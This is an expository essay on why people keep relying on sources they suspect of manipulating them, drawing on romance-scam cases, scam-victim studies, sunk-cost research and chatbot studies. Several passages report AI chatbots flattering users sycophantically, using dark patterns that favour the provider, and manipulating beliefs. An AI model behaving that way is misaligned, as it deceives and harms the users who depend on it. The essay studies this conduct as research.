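# Why People Keep Relying on Systems They Suspect of Manipulating Them

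## What it means to rely on something you suspect

People often keep paying a source, or taking its advice, after they begin to suspect that it is manipulating them. Fraud researchers see this in scam victims, and psychologists have studied parts of it in laboratory experiments with advisers who have a conflict of interest. The problem now also arises with artificial intelligence, because many people take advice from chatbots whose aims they cannot inspect.

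Linderman (2026), in *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, documents Jean Booth's case for the Associated Press from a year of interviews and more than 10,000 messages. In January 2025 Booth, who was 43, newly divorced and out of work, began writing to someone on a dating site who called himself Donnie and claimed to be a soldier overseas. In mid-February he asked her for money, saying that his small daughter's nanny was threatening to abandon the child. Booth wrote back that he had done everything people had warned her about and that "part of me knew the whole time". He berated her for doubting him, and after two days she apologised and sent $7,800. She gave him more than $90,000 over 237 days, and they never met.

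Much of the confusion in this field comes from answering questions like "Did Booth trust Donnie?" with only a yes or no, as one could in everyday speech.

### Trust, reliance, suspicion, compliance

Trust is the belief that a source is competent, honest and well disposed towards you. Reliance is acting on what the source tells you, or continuing to use it, whatever you believe about it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people work with automated machinery, defines trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, with trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other scholars have defined trust as a willingness to make yourself vulnerable, or as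 the state of being vulnerable. Under that last definition, Booth trusted Donnie simply because she paid him, and it would make no sense to ask why people rely on what they distrust.

To suspect a source is to take seriously the possibility that it is working against your interests, without being certain. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as the combination of uncertainty, extra mental work (such as thinking up other explanations for what looks wrong) and a perception of ill intent. The perception of ill intent separates suspicion from a mere lack of trust. A student who thinks a chatbot is bad at mathematics, for example, distrusts it without suspecting it of anything. Someone who is sure a source is cheating them is no longer just suspicious, and their continued reliance on it needs a separate explanation.

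Compliance is doing what a message or adviser asks, with or without believing it. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define it similarly, as acquiescence to a request, and add that the target always recognises the urging. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, uses the word more narrowly, for going along with someone to win approval or a reward, or to avoid a penalty. Kelman expects people to behave this way only while the other party can observe them. The broader meaning is more useful for scams and chatbots, since many people who answer a dubious email don't care about the sender's approval. Under either definition, Kelman's main point still holds that outward agreement and inward acceptance are different processes with different causes. In Kelman's early work with schoolchildren, the pressure that produced the most agreement did not produce the most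 change of mind.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a broad term for attempts to change what someone thinks or does by giving reasons they can weigh. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation, which happens without the target's full awareness or understanding, with honest and rational argument. They also note that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

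The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If that is right, a person who sees through an attempt to manipulate them is no longer being manipulated, and most of the cases this subject covers are not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples that are difficult for this view. People commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, though all three are fairly obvious to the target. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

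Rival accounts treat manipulation either as trickery, which leads the target into a faulty belief or emotion, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. In the standard example of pressure, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient remains unconvinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Robert Noggle has tried to unite the two accounts by saying that both trickery and pressure induce a mistake, which in the case of pressure is choosing against your own better judgement. That would describe many people who keep using a system they suspect, although it is unclear whether pressure works this way. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation can't be strictly defined, and that we can only judge how closely something resembles clear cases of it.

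Defining manipulation as either hiding an aim or exploiting a weakness leaves open what the two have in common, but it does allow for someone to notice manipulation and still be subject to it. Donnie used both kinds. His identity was false, and when Booth told him she was starting to feel that money was the main thing he wanted, he appealed openly to her love for him, asking, "How can you love a man and not believe him?"

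### Why belief and action can part

A belief has no price until someone acts on it, whereas an act has costs and benefits that depend on much besides belief. Suppose a person puts the chance that a source is honest at *p*. Relying on it brings a gain *G* if it is honest and a loss *L* if it is not, and the best alternative is worth *A*. On the person's own estimate, relying is worthwhile when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *A*.

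Trust affects this decision only through *p*, the probability that the source is honest. Suppose someone thinks the source is probably crooked and puts *p* at 0.3. They stand to gain $500 or lose $100, and their other options are worth nothing. The expected value of relying on the source is $150 minus $70, or $80, so it makes sense to go ahead. If the possible loss rises to $300, the expected value falls to minus $60 and it no longer makes sense, even though their trust in the source hasn't changed.

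People can also trust something without relying on it. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, and mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students. The students trusted their teaching assistants more than AI, but went to the AI because it would not judge them.

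People don't necessarily do this calculation, and those who do may get it wrong or ignore the answer. The inequality shows only that we can't conclude she believed him just because she paid.

### Three situations

People can be suspicious from the start. Someone opens an email about an unclaimed inheritance, thinks it is probably a fraud, and replies. A customer meets a financial adviser knowing that the adviser earns a commission on one of the products. These people have nothing invested yet and are deciding whether to begin.

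Suspicion can also grow during a relationship, when a person has to decide whether to leave and would lose something by leaving. Booth's doubts grew this way. In April, a paid image search turned up the man in Donnie's photographs posing beside a woman in a wedding photo booth, and that woman's Facebook page had dozens of the pictures Donnie had sent. But Booth had a reason to hope that what she had learned was false. She would be homeless on May 1, because Donnie had promised her his house and she had not looked for another place to live.

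The doubt can also come from outside, as a warning that the person half accepts. Booth's sisters and friends told her that Donnie was a scammer. She knew they could be right, but wondered what would happen if they were wrong. *The Perfect Scam*, a podcast from AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a father, Alfred Mancinelli, who had once had a million dollars in retirement savings. His family spent a couple of years trying to stop him sending money to criminals he had met online. At times he seemed to realise what was happening, and at other times he could not stop. Someone who rejects a warning outright is in a different position, because they have no suspicion to act against. Experts quoted in AARP's *It Can Be Agony When a Loved One Is a Scam Victim* describe victims who remain convinced, after heavy losses, that the payoff is still coming.

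One person can experience all of this, as Booth did, but a study usually covers only part of it. If participants in an experiment learn about an adviser's commission before they receive any advice, the experiment measures the effects of suspicion that was there from the start. The result may not apply to somebody eight months into an attachment. A label that appears halfway through a chat is closer to the friend's warning, but the user may not believe it.

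### A test for a true case

A case belongs to this subject if the person suspected the source at the time rather than only afterwards, could have stopped relying on it, and kept relying on it after the suspicion began.

The condition about timing is the hardest to establish, because people who have lost money to a fraud look back and see signs everywhere. "I always knew" may be an accurate memory or something they came to believe later to protect their pride. Even Booth's February message is partly retrospective. It proves that she doubted Donnie on the evening she wrote it, but it is weaker evidence about the weeks before. Her case is a good one because she put her doubt in writing before the $7,800 payment. In late April, a day after she confronted him about the photographs, he asked for almost $9,000 more. She demanded a time-stamped picture and did not get it. She told him he would shatter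 her heart if she trusted him blindly and he failed to appear, and then she sent the money. Between these episodes she talked herself out of her suspicion more than once, so a strict reading would count only the payments she made while she doubted him, which clearly include some of hers.

By contrast, Elizabeth, another of Donnie's victims, had drained her savings and taken out two loans for him, and when Booth turned up at her door, her first thought was that her boyfriend had died in action. She still believed in him, so her losses up to that day were a case of successful deception. The same goes for most participants in a writing experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, where an AI system's suggestions shifted people's views and fewer than 30% detected its bias. Cases where people never noticed show how well concealment works, but they cannot explain why anyone carries on after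 noticing.

People who could not leave fail the test for a different reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that someone may put little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. This is true of an employee whose company runs all its scheduling through one program, and of anyone who pays under threat. One philosophical definition of coercion provides a workable threshold, which is incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to refuse. Below that threshold, leaving may be expensive or lonely, but it remains possible. Booth faced no threat of that kind, though by May she had arranged her housing around Donnie's promises, and it was becoming less clear that she was below the threshold. Many users who feel they have no good alternative to a service are also close to it.

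### When carrying on is reasonable

A person can pass the test and still be reasonable, because a biased source can carry information, and someone who knows roughly how it is biased can correct for the bias.

A buyer is trying to value a used car. Her own guess has a typical error (a standard deviation) of $2,000. She knows the dealer overstates values by $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000. She subtracts $1,000 from his figure and averages the result with her own guess, weighting each in proportion to its precision. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other, her typical error falls to about $900, less than half of what it was. She is right that the dealer overstates values, but she still does better by correcting his figure and using it than by ignoring it or taking it at face value.

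The calculation works only if the dealer's figure has some connection to the car. Donnie's announcements of his return had no connection to any flight, and the right response to a message like that is to disregard it entirely. The calculation also requires knowing how much the figure is inflated. An adviser who learns that you subtract $1,000 can add $2,000 next time.

When answers are easy to check, people need to know less about the bias. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can often compare an answer with an outside source in moments, or ask again, whereas people seldom can when an expert system gives one recommendation at the moment of decision. Someone who suspects a chatbot of favouring its owner's products may sensibly keep using it to make a shortlist and then look up the prices elsewhere, though such checks help less with advice about a marriage.

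Dropping a source can also be a mistake. Lee and See distinguish misuse of automation, which is relying on it when one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting its capabilities. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system failed, and paper-mill operators who lost the benefit of automatic controllers by refusing to use them. These machines were fallible, but nobody had set them against their users, so they are only partly comparable to a manipulative source. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which does address manipulative AI, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) also regard overly broad distrust as a harm in itself. They note that learning an AI system is manipulating you does not tell you what to do about its advice.

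### What kinds of evidence there are

Interviews and case reports give people's reasons in their own words, but mostly from memory; dated messages like Booth's are a rare exception. Simulated scams and phishing tests record whether people respond to a realistic lure, usually at little risk to them. Laboratory experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides who receives which warning, but the sums are small and the relationship lasts minutes. Surveys reach many users but depend on what they are willing to say. Records of real use show behavior on a larger scale than any other source, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chatbot conversations capture what users say next and reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. To identify a true case, a study has to measure both suspicion and subsequent reliance in the same person, and few do.

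## Explanations and what each one predicts

People can recognise a sales tactic and still choose to buy. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Refusal is only one way of coping. A shopper who realises that a salesman is flattering her can walk out, but she can also bring a friend next time, question him to find out what he knows, or enjoy the compliment and ask him for the coat in another size. She may still buy the coat because it serves her own goals.

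Recognition still matters in this account because it changes what a message means to the recipient. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant's page on the review site Yelp that lacks a hygiene grade. People may take the gap for a glitch unless they have considered why a business might leave the grade out, in which case they may see a trick. Even a small change of format can affect which knowledge people draw on, so someone who notices missing information on a website might overlook it when talking to a chatbot. Once a message's meaning has changed for them, people may resist it, and according to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, some go on to distrust a whole trade, deciding for instance that all advertising is untruthful.

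Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the persuasion knowledge model with inspiring work in consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields. But the model allows for so many responses that we can't predict which one a person will choose without also knowing what they stand to gain and lose.

### The condition for continuing

The simple inequality for relying on a source used *p* for the chance that the source is honest, *G* for the gain if it is, *L* for the loss if it is not, and *A* for the best alternative. Two more quantities matter for someone who is already using the source. One is *B*, a benefit that arrives whether or not the source is honest, such as company or entertainment. The other is *C*, the cost of leaving, which might be a lost address book or a painful conversation. On their own estimates, people do better to continue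 when

*pG* + *B* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *A* − *C*.

The left side is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The right side is the value of the best alternative minus the burden of switching to it. Neither side includes money already spent, because it is gone whether the person stays or leaves.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her chatbot gives honest advice. Honest advice would be worth $50 a month to her and dishonest advice would cost her $40, so she expects to lose $22 a month by following it. If nothing else counted, she should stop. But she enjoys the conversations, which she values at $10 a month, and moving her notes elsewhere would cost her the equivalent of $15 a month. Continuing costs her $12 a month and leaving costs $15, so she stays. She would leave if she had only the enjoyment or only the trouble of moving to keep her there.

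All of these quantities are as the person perceives them. Someone may stay because no alternative exists or because they haven't heard of the one that does, and the two cases call for different help.

### A long-odds gamble

*The psychology of scams* (2009), a report by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator, includes an interview with a man who sent £12 to claim a promised £5,800. He said he knew he would not get the prize, but "it's quite a small risk compared to the five thousand eight hundred quid".

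He pays the £12 whether or not the prize exists, so the bet has a positive expected value when *p* × £5,800 is more than £12, or when *p* is above about 0.21% (1 in 483). Ordinary suspicion is far too weak to make the bet unfavourable. Someone who is 90% sure that the letter is a scam still has an expected profit of £568, and someone who is 99% sure has an expected profit of £46. The expected value becomes negative only when the person is more than about 99.79% sure.

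If all the letters are fraudulent, a man who answers 100 of them loses £1,200. But if he believes that one letter in a hundred is genuine, he should expect about a 37% chance of losing all 100 times, so the loss gives him only weak grounds for changing his mind.

He could have spotted two flaws in this reasoning. The fraudster chooses the size of the prize and can promise £58,000 as easily as £5,800, which lowers the break-even chance to about 1 in 4,800. A sensible recipient would become more doubtful as the promise grew. He is also likely to lose more than the £12, because people who respond tend to end up on what fraudsters call a "suckers list" and receive more approaches. If those approaches cost him another £300 on average whenever the letter is a scam, the break-even chance rises to about 5%. That gives him a much better reason to throw the letter away, though someone who is only 90%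 sure it is a scam would still reply.

If people are gambling, fewer should reply as the stake rises or the prize shrinks, and people who are certain of the fraud should not reply at all. The man said he knew he would not win. Taken literally, this is evidence that he was not gambling when he paid, but he may only have meant that winning was very unlikely.

This explanation also doesn't easily account for secrecy. The Office of Fair Trading study found that some victims hid their decision from family or friends, almost as if they feared having their own doubts confirmed. A person who is comfortable with the odds has less to hide, although some lottery players hide their tickets too. The Exeter psychologists compare such victims to people in "multiple self" models of choice, in which a far-sighted planner and an impulsive doer share one mind. In that case, the decision may not rest on a single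 value of *p*, and a delay before payment could help by giving the planner time.

### Sunk cost and commitment

The same study also quotes the £12 payment, in almost the same words, as evidence of a sunk cost effect. The speaker says he has already spent money he cannot get back, "so I'm going to go ahead and send the twelve quid". The two quotations probably come from one man and suggest two motives for the same payment. These motives will be hard to separate using interviews alone.

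The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what you have already spent on it, even though continuing cannot recover that money. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company that could spend $1 million on developing a plane invisible to radar, after a rival had begun selling a better one. When the money would finish a $10 million project that was already 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend it. When the company had not started the project, only 10 of 60 did.

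This comparison isn't clean, because for the same extra million, one group got a $10 million plane and the other got a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer tried a version in which the new plane cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students agreed, but this group had to spend ten times as much from then on.

Their theatre experiment avoids the problem by randomly charging season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Everyone held the same ticket, so the price should not have affected which plays were worth attending. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the differences barely reached statistical significance. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

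Past spending can affect more than one term in the condition for continuing. Students who read about the nearly finished plane put its chance of success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 for those who read about the new proposal, so sunk costs may raise *p*. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision to continue or followed from it. They also argue that stopping forces people to admit they wasted money, which is unpleasant and adds to *C*. A person who is already far behind may also feel a further small loss less strongly, which lowers *L*.

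Commitment can influence people even when they haven't spent any money. A scammer may first ask only for a phone call, and someone who has made the call may then pay to be consistent with that first step.

Chatbot users often invest time and effort rather than money, and it is less clear that these investments make people as reluctant to quit. *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker* (Chambers, 2023) discusses a replication that tested whether sunk costs matter less for time than for money, with mixed results. Bogdanov (2026) notes that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an apparent sunk cost effect for mental effort. Sunk costs are therefore a less certain explanation for why people keep talking to a chatbot than for why they keep paying for one.

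The sunk cost explanation predicts that, among people with the same doubts and prospects, those who have paid more will be more likely to continue, and that a refund would lead some of them to leave. It cannot explain why anyone answers a first letter. A survey could find that people who paid more are more likely to continue even if sunk cost had no effect, because those who paid most may have believed most at the start. A proper test has to randomly vary how much people paid earlier, as the theatre experiment did.

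### The social cost of showing distrust

Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and mentions that the drug's manufacturer pays him for each patient he refers. Before he mentioned the fee, his patient could have refused because she disliked risk or was happy with her present drug. Now a refusal looks like an accusation. Psychologists use the term insinuation anxiety for the reluctance to reject advice because doing so would signal that you think the adviser is corrupt. The disclosure has lowered *p* but raised *C*, so she may be no less likely to agree than before. Experiments, most of them using imagined visits to a doctor, have found that such disclosures lower trust and increase the pressure to agree.

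A similar pressure comes from not wanting to seem unhelpful. An adviser who says he earns a bonus if you accept can appear to be asking for a favour. This pressure differs from reluctance to accuse him of bias. Everyone assumes a used-car salesman wants to sell, so doubting his advice accuses him of nothing new, but he can still plead that he will lose his job unless he makes one more sale.

Both pressures depend on an audience, so if they explain why people follow advice they distrust, more people should refuse when they can decide in private or when they learn about the fee from someone other than the adviser. If people comply just as often through an anonymous form, something else is responsible. The explanation also looks weaker for chatbots, at least for users who think a machine cannot take offence. Graduate students told Pal, Duddu and colleagues that they went to AI because it would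 not judge them, and they seem to have felt less social pressure there than with their teaching assistants. A companion chatbot might bring some of the pressure back by acting hurt, much as Donnie treated Booth's doubts as a failure of love.

### A need the source meets

People may also stay because they get something that does not depend on the source's honesty. For a lonely person, an evening of affectionate messages may be worth having even if the sender is lying. This benefit is *B* in the condition, and because it is not multiplied by *p*, it may not shrink as suspicion grows. Attachment also raises *C*, because leaving means losing someone.

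*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how people responded when they noticed sycophancy in ChatGPT, meaning a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy. Some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery, and some found that ChatGPT's feedback no longer meant anything. Others still valued it as accessible therapeutic support, or related its behaviour to principles of psychotherapy. The discovery seems to have mattered most to people who wanted an honest assessment, while those who wanted comfort kept much of the benefit. The comfort could still do harm, and some users worried that constant validation would encourage people to cut off friends and family.

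Tens of millions of people report using AI companion services, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but there is no reason to assume that most of them suspect manipulation.

Scams can also meet needs. The Office of Fair Trading study suggests that sending money and waiting for an answer may be exciting in itself, perhaps especially for people who doubt the prize is real. On this view, the man pays £12 for a week of hope, much as he might buy a lottery ticket, and may get what he paid for even if he never wins.

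If people stay to meet a need, proof that the source is dishonest should have little effect, but another way of meeting the need should draw them away. New users with a strong need should also stay as readily as old ones, which a sunk-cost explanation would not predict. Loneliness is an ambiguous measure of need. The Exeter psychologists point out that friends and relatives help people control their emotions, so an isolated person may stay because they want company or because nobody is there to talk them out of it. Finding them a companion who knows nothing about the scam would help distinguish between these two reasons.

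### Resignation and lack of alternatives

Someone can keep using a service they thoroughly distrust because the alternatives look no better. In this case, *A* is low or *C* is high, and *p* hardly matters.

When people use a service to reach each other, the value of leaving also depends on what others do. Suppose a social media app does a student slightly more harm than good, so that staying is worth −2 to her. Leaving alone is worth −8, because she would miss her friends' plans, and leaving together with them is worth 0. She will stay, and so will her friends if they are in the same position, even though they would all prefer that the app not exist. Economists have investigated this by comparing how much users would want to be paid to leave alone with how much they would want if everybody left together.

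Resignation in the stricter sense is a belief that resistance is pointless, and that belief can be mistaken. For example, a user may assume that every chatbot manipulates people equally without having compared any. Telling her about a better service would test whether she stays because of a false belief about *A*. If she believes the information and still stays, the difficulty of switching may be keeping her there, and making it easy to transfer her history and contacts would test that. If she knows she could move easily and for free to an equally good service that she trusts, but still doesn't, then lack of alternatives does not explain why she stays.

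Continued use alone does not show resignation. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, most participants rarely abandoned a chatbot after it gave bad answers, but tended to ask it fewer questions of the kind it had handled badly. This looks more like sensible adjustment to a useful tool than resignation, though the students were reacting to errors rather than to signs that the chatbot was working against them. Their behavior still shows that people can reduce one kind of use without leaving entirely, which a study that counts only closed accounts would not detect.

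### Overconfidence in one's own resistance

A person may keep relying on the system because they think noticing its influence is enough to counter it. They accept that the source is biased but expect to correct for the bias, so they underestimate *L*.

Someone who corrects for a source's bias can still do worse than if they had ignored the source, if the correction is too small. Suppose the used-car dealer overstates values by $4,000, but the buyer subtracts only $1,000. Because she gives his corrected figure four-fifths of the weight, her valuation will be $2,400 too high on average. Her typical error will be about $2,560, compared with $2,000 if she had ignored him.

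The Office of Fair Trading study found that people with experience of legitimate prize draws and lotteries seemed more likely to fall for prize draw and lottery scams, and that people with some knowledge of investments seemed more likely to fall for investment scams. Victims also reported thinking more about the content of scams than non-victims did. The study interprets the effect of knowledge as overconfidence. But people who enjoy lotteries probably also read more lottery letters and want the prizes more, and many non-victims throw such letters away without thinking about them. Some victims were overconfident in the authorities instead, and believed the law would protect them if anything went wrong.

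Some people carry on for nearly the opposite reason. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people respond to dark patterns in chatbots, which are conversational habits that steer users towards what serves the provider at the user's expense. A few participants let odd behaviour pass because they doubted their own judgement. One began to suspect the chatbot but did not trust the suspicion, saying, "I'm not sure if it was intentional". Another, who rated their own knowledge of AI at 2 out of 5, suspected nothing and treated a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact. Training that makes people less sure of themselves could help overconfident users but leave those who already doubt their suspicions worse off.

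Researchers can test overconfidence by asking people how well they can resist a source and then measuring how much it influences them. If the explanation is right, confident people who suspect the source will use it more, it will influence them more than they expect, and showing them how much it did will make them more careful. If it influences them less than others, their confidence was justified. Questionnaires about knowledge are a poor substitute, since the study of Chinese teenagers suggests that students overrated their understanding of AI because of superficial exposure.

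### Influence that persists after the source is discredited

Suppose a chatbot tells a man a certain mattress lasts 15 years. He later learns that the chatbot's owner sells the mattress, and he decides to ignore the recommendation. When he compares prices the next day, he still divides the mattress's price by 15 to get its yearly cost. He no longer trusts the chatbot but still relies on its claim, perhaps without realising it.

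In this explanation, unlike the others, the person may already have decided to leave. Suspicion changes *p*, but a claim he absorbed earlier still affects what he thinks the options are worth. Psychologists have found that people can keep reasoning from a claim after learning it is false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some evidence that AI's influence lasts, but notes that researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and need more studies under realistic conditions.

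A result from Smith and colleagues suggests another way a system can keep influencing people who suspect it of manipulation. When they told participants about an AI system's manipulative tactics, ratings of how ethical it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations, but ratings of how capable it was fell by only 0.52. Someone who thinks a source is dishonest but capable still has a reason to believe the parts of its advice that seem neutral.

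Testing whether a claim still influences people after they learn that its source was corrupt requires a comparison group that never heard the claim. If both groups make the same judgements, the claim's influence has not persisted. If the people who heard it still make judgements closer to the source's, persistence is the likely cause, provided that they believed the warning about the source. Cutting off further contact with the source would not remove the effect, but a convincing replacement for the claim should reduce it. For a claim about how long a mattress lasts, the replacement could be an independent test showing that it lasts seven years.

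### Which protections follow

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. Jean Booth had sent Donnie thousands of dollars, was attached to him and was counting on his house. If she had gotten her money back, she would still have loved him and had no home.

The explanations also differ on what information can achieve. The Office of Fair Trading study recommends that people who receive an unsolicited offer ask "How much could I lose here?" For someone treating the offer as a gamble, the obvious answer is £12, which makes replying look better. The study's advice that a suspected scam is almost certainly a scam is more useful, but it stops this bet only if "almost certainly" means more than 99.79%. The study's message that nobody ever wins against a scammer is the right one because it sets *p* to zero.

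Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were as prone to the sunk cost effect as those who had not, so explaining the error may not help much either. Warnings can even backfire. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) reviewed experiments that warned people of a coming appeal, and found that on topics people cared less about, the warning itself moved them towards agreement before the appeal arrived. They think the warning made people consider the embarrassing possibility that they were gullible, and that agreeing early made that possibility less threatening.

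Information can still help. Smith and colleagues' disclosures reduced belief shift, the change in people's ratings of a statement over a conversation. For each explanation, the table lists the protection that should work and the effect to expect from simply telling people that a source is manipulating them.

| Explanation | What it changes | Protection that should work | Likely effect of disclosure alone |
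|---|---|---|---|
| Long-odds gamble | *G* is huge beside *L* | Convincing people that the chance of a prize is zero; blocking the payment | Small, unless it produces near-certainty |
| Sunk cost and commitment | Raises *p* and *C*, or makes *L* feel smaller | Refunds; spending limits set before the first payment; letting someone else decide on the next one | Small, and admitting the waste may hurt more |
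| Social cost of showing distrust | Raises *C* | A private way to refuse; disclosure by a third party | Can increase the pressure if it comes from the adviser |
| Attachment or an unmet need | Adds *B* and raises *C* | Another source of company, comfort or help | Small for people who want comfort; larger for people who want honest assessment |
| Resignation and lack of alternatives | Lowers *A* or raises *C* | Better alternatives; easy transfer of data and contacts; leaving as a group; rules that bind every provider | Small, unless it also points to a usable alternative |
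| Overconfidence | Makes *L* look too small | Showing people how far the source moved them; restricting the tactic itself | Small, because people think they have already corrected for the influence |
| Persisting influence | Distorts the estimated value of the options | Replacing the false claim with a well-supported one; preventing exposure | Lowers trust in the source but only partly undoes its claims |

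## What scam victims say about their own doubts

The Exeter psychologists interviewed 30 people from across the UK for the Office of Fair Trading study and paid them £50 each. They found participants through media advertisements, complaints to the regulator or its advice line, and a questionnaire. All 30 thought of themselves as victims, but two turned out to be relatives of victims and three had fallen for a scam without losing any money. The psychologists analysed the other 25 interviews, which covered fake lotteries and prize draws, bogus racing tips, and get-rich and work-from-home schemes.

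Some of the 25 already doubted the offer when they paid. One man, who had sent some money and was deciding whether to send more, said he was "in between the two", because he wanted the offer to be real but knew there might be something false about it. A woman with a long history of disappointments threw most such letters away, but if one looked different she would "give it a go". She told herself she was a fool even before she replied.

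The psychologists say that some victims were taking a long-odds gamble, like the man who sent £12 for a prize he did not expect to get. Some interviewees also feared regret. One said that after throwing the letter away they would have wondered, "should I have had that money?" People who throw the letter away never learn whether the prize was real, so some may pay a small sum just to stop wondering. If so, people would reply less often when they knew they would later be told whether the prize existed.

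When people explain themselves afterwards, they may overestimate how much the prize influenced them. In the same project's mailing experiment, a larger prize raised the stated likelihood of replying among people who could see at once that the letter was research, but not among those who came across the mock scam first.

The fraudsters rarely had to answer doubts, because they could hurry people past them. One victim said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it". Another had considered that it might "all go pear shaped" but felt safe because he had the company's address and telephone number. He accepted that *p* in the condition for continuing might be low, but he thought *L* was small because he expected to get his money back.

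### Hiding the decision

Many of the victims told nobody they were thinking of replying, because they did not want anyone to blame them or stop them. One woman kept it from her husband because she thought he would call her a damn fool. "I didn't want him sticking his oar in," she said.

The psychologists' idea that such victims feared having their doubts confirmed goes beyond what the woman said. People often hide purchases they have no doubts about to avoid an argument. But she could predict her husband's objection, so she knew how the offer would look to a sensible person, though she still needed to accept that he would be right.

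An anonymous checking service would help to separate the two motives. People who only want to avoid a row at home should be happy to use it, while those who are afraid of having their doubts confirmed should still avoid it.

The psychologists also sent out a questionnaire that included a scale measuring the need for privacy. They found no evidence that any of its scales distinguished victims from non-victims better than the others, so the results don't show that secrecy matters more than the other factors measured.

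### Effort and knowledge

The questionnaire went first to a panel of research volunteers, who returned 103 usable copies, and then to households in two Somerset towns, which returned 116. The response rate in the towns was only 15%. About one person in ten in each group reported being a victim, so each set of results depends on about a dozen victims.

The extra mental effort that victims reported could be a sign of suspicion, or they could have spent a long time planning what to do with the money. We can't tell which from the questionnaire, because it measured how hard people thought but not what they concluded.

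The finding that knowledge of a field can raise the risk comes from the interviews, as none of the questionnaire's 14 scales measured knowledge. One victim had dealt with stockbrokers in London, and it did not occur to him that the people selling him shares might be different. Another had worked for years in the industry he was investing in and did not think he had any doubts at the time. Knowledge seems to have kept both victims from becoming suspicious, so their cases don't show people acting against their doubts. A third victim comes closer to doing that. He kept telephoning the scammers and tried "to play them at the same game", so he seems to have noticed what they were doing and expected to beat them.

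In contrast, research by the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the US stockbroker regulator, and the research organisation RAND found that people with higher financial literacy were better at identifying fraud. People who could name certain kinds of fraud were also more likely to have avoided losses. Knowing how a fraud works may protect people in a way that knowing about shares does not. That would only partly explain the conflicting findings, because financial literacy includes some knowledge of investing.

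Confidence in spotting fraud is a poor guide to whether people would avoid it. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) report in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* that 71% of respondents were confident they could spot investment fraud, but 63% would have put money into an opportunity that showed several signs of it. If both figures describe the same people, at least 34% were confident and would still have invested. They may have missed the signs or noticed them and gone ahead, but it would be reliance despite suspicion only if they had noticed them.

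### How romance fraudsters answer doubt

A romance fraudster, who may have spent months on one person, has more reason to deal with that person's doubts individually than a prize-draw scammer, who can do without any particular victim.

The psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed 20 victims of romance fraud, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000. In *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) describes a woman who wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, which reminded her of the well-known Nigerian email scam. When she asked about it, the offender said a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work. Other victims asked for proof and received boarding passes or letters with stolen logos.

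Some offenders responded to a refusal by threatening to leave. Pam and the man she thought she was seeing broke up, then made up over email, and she sent the money. But Mark had started asking more questions, and when an offender put similar pressure on him, becoming aggressive and accusing him of not caring, he left without having lost anything.

Whitty thinks the difference depends largely on how well the offender has built the relationship before asking for money. She describes a man who broke off contact with a supposed girlfriend after two weeks, when she said she needed cash on a business trip to Nigeria. At the same time, someone claiming to live in Romania was also deceiving him. That person had waited more than a year before asking for money, and he believed the relationship was genuine. Since the same man doubted one fraudster and trusted the other, his general knowledge of scams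 can't explain the difference.

Most of the victims said a friend or relative had warned them during the scam, but they dismissed the warnings, even when they heard about similar cases. Whitty explains this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away. If that is right, a woman who has explained away the Nigerian airline is acting on what she believes when she pays the general. But in an interview years later, she could easily describe her afternoon of doubt and the payment she made the following week as if they happened at the same time.

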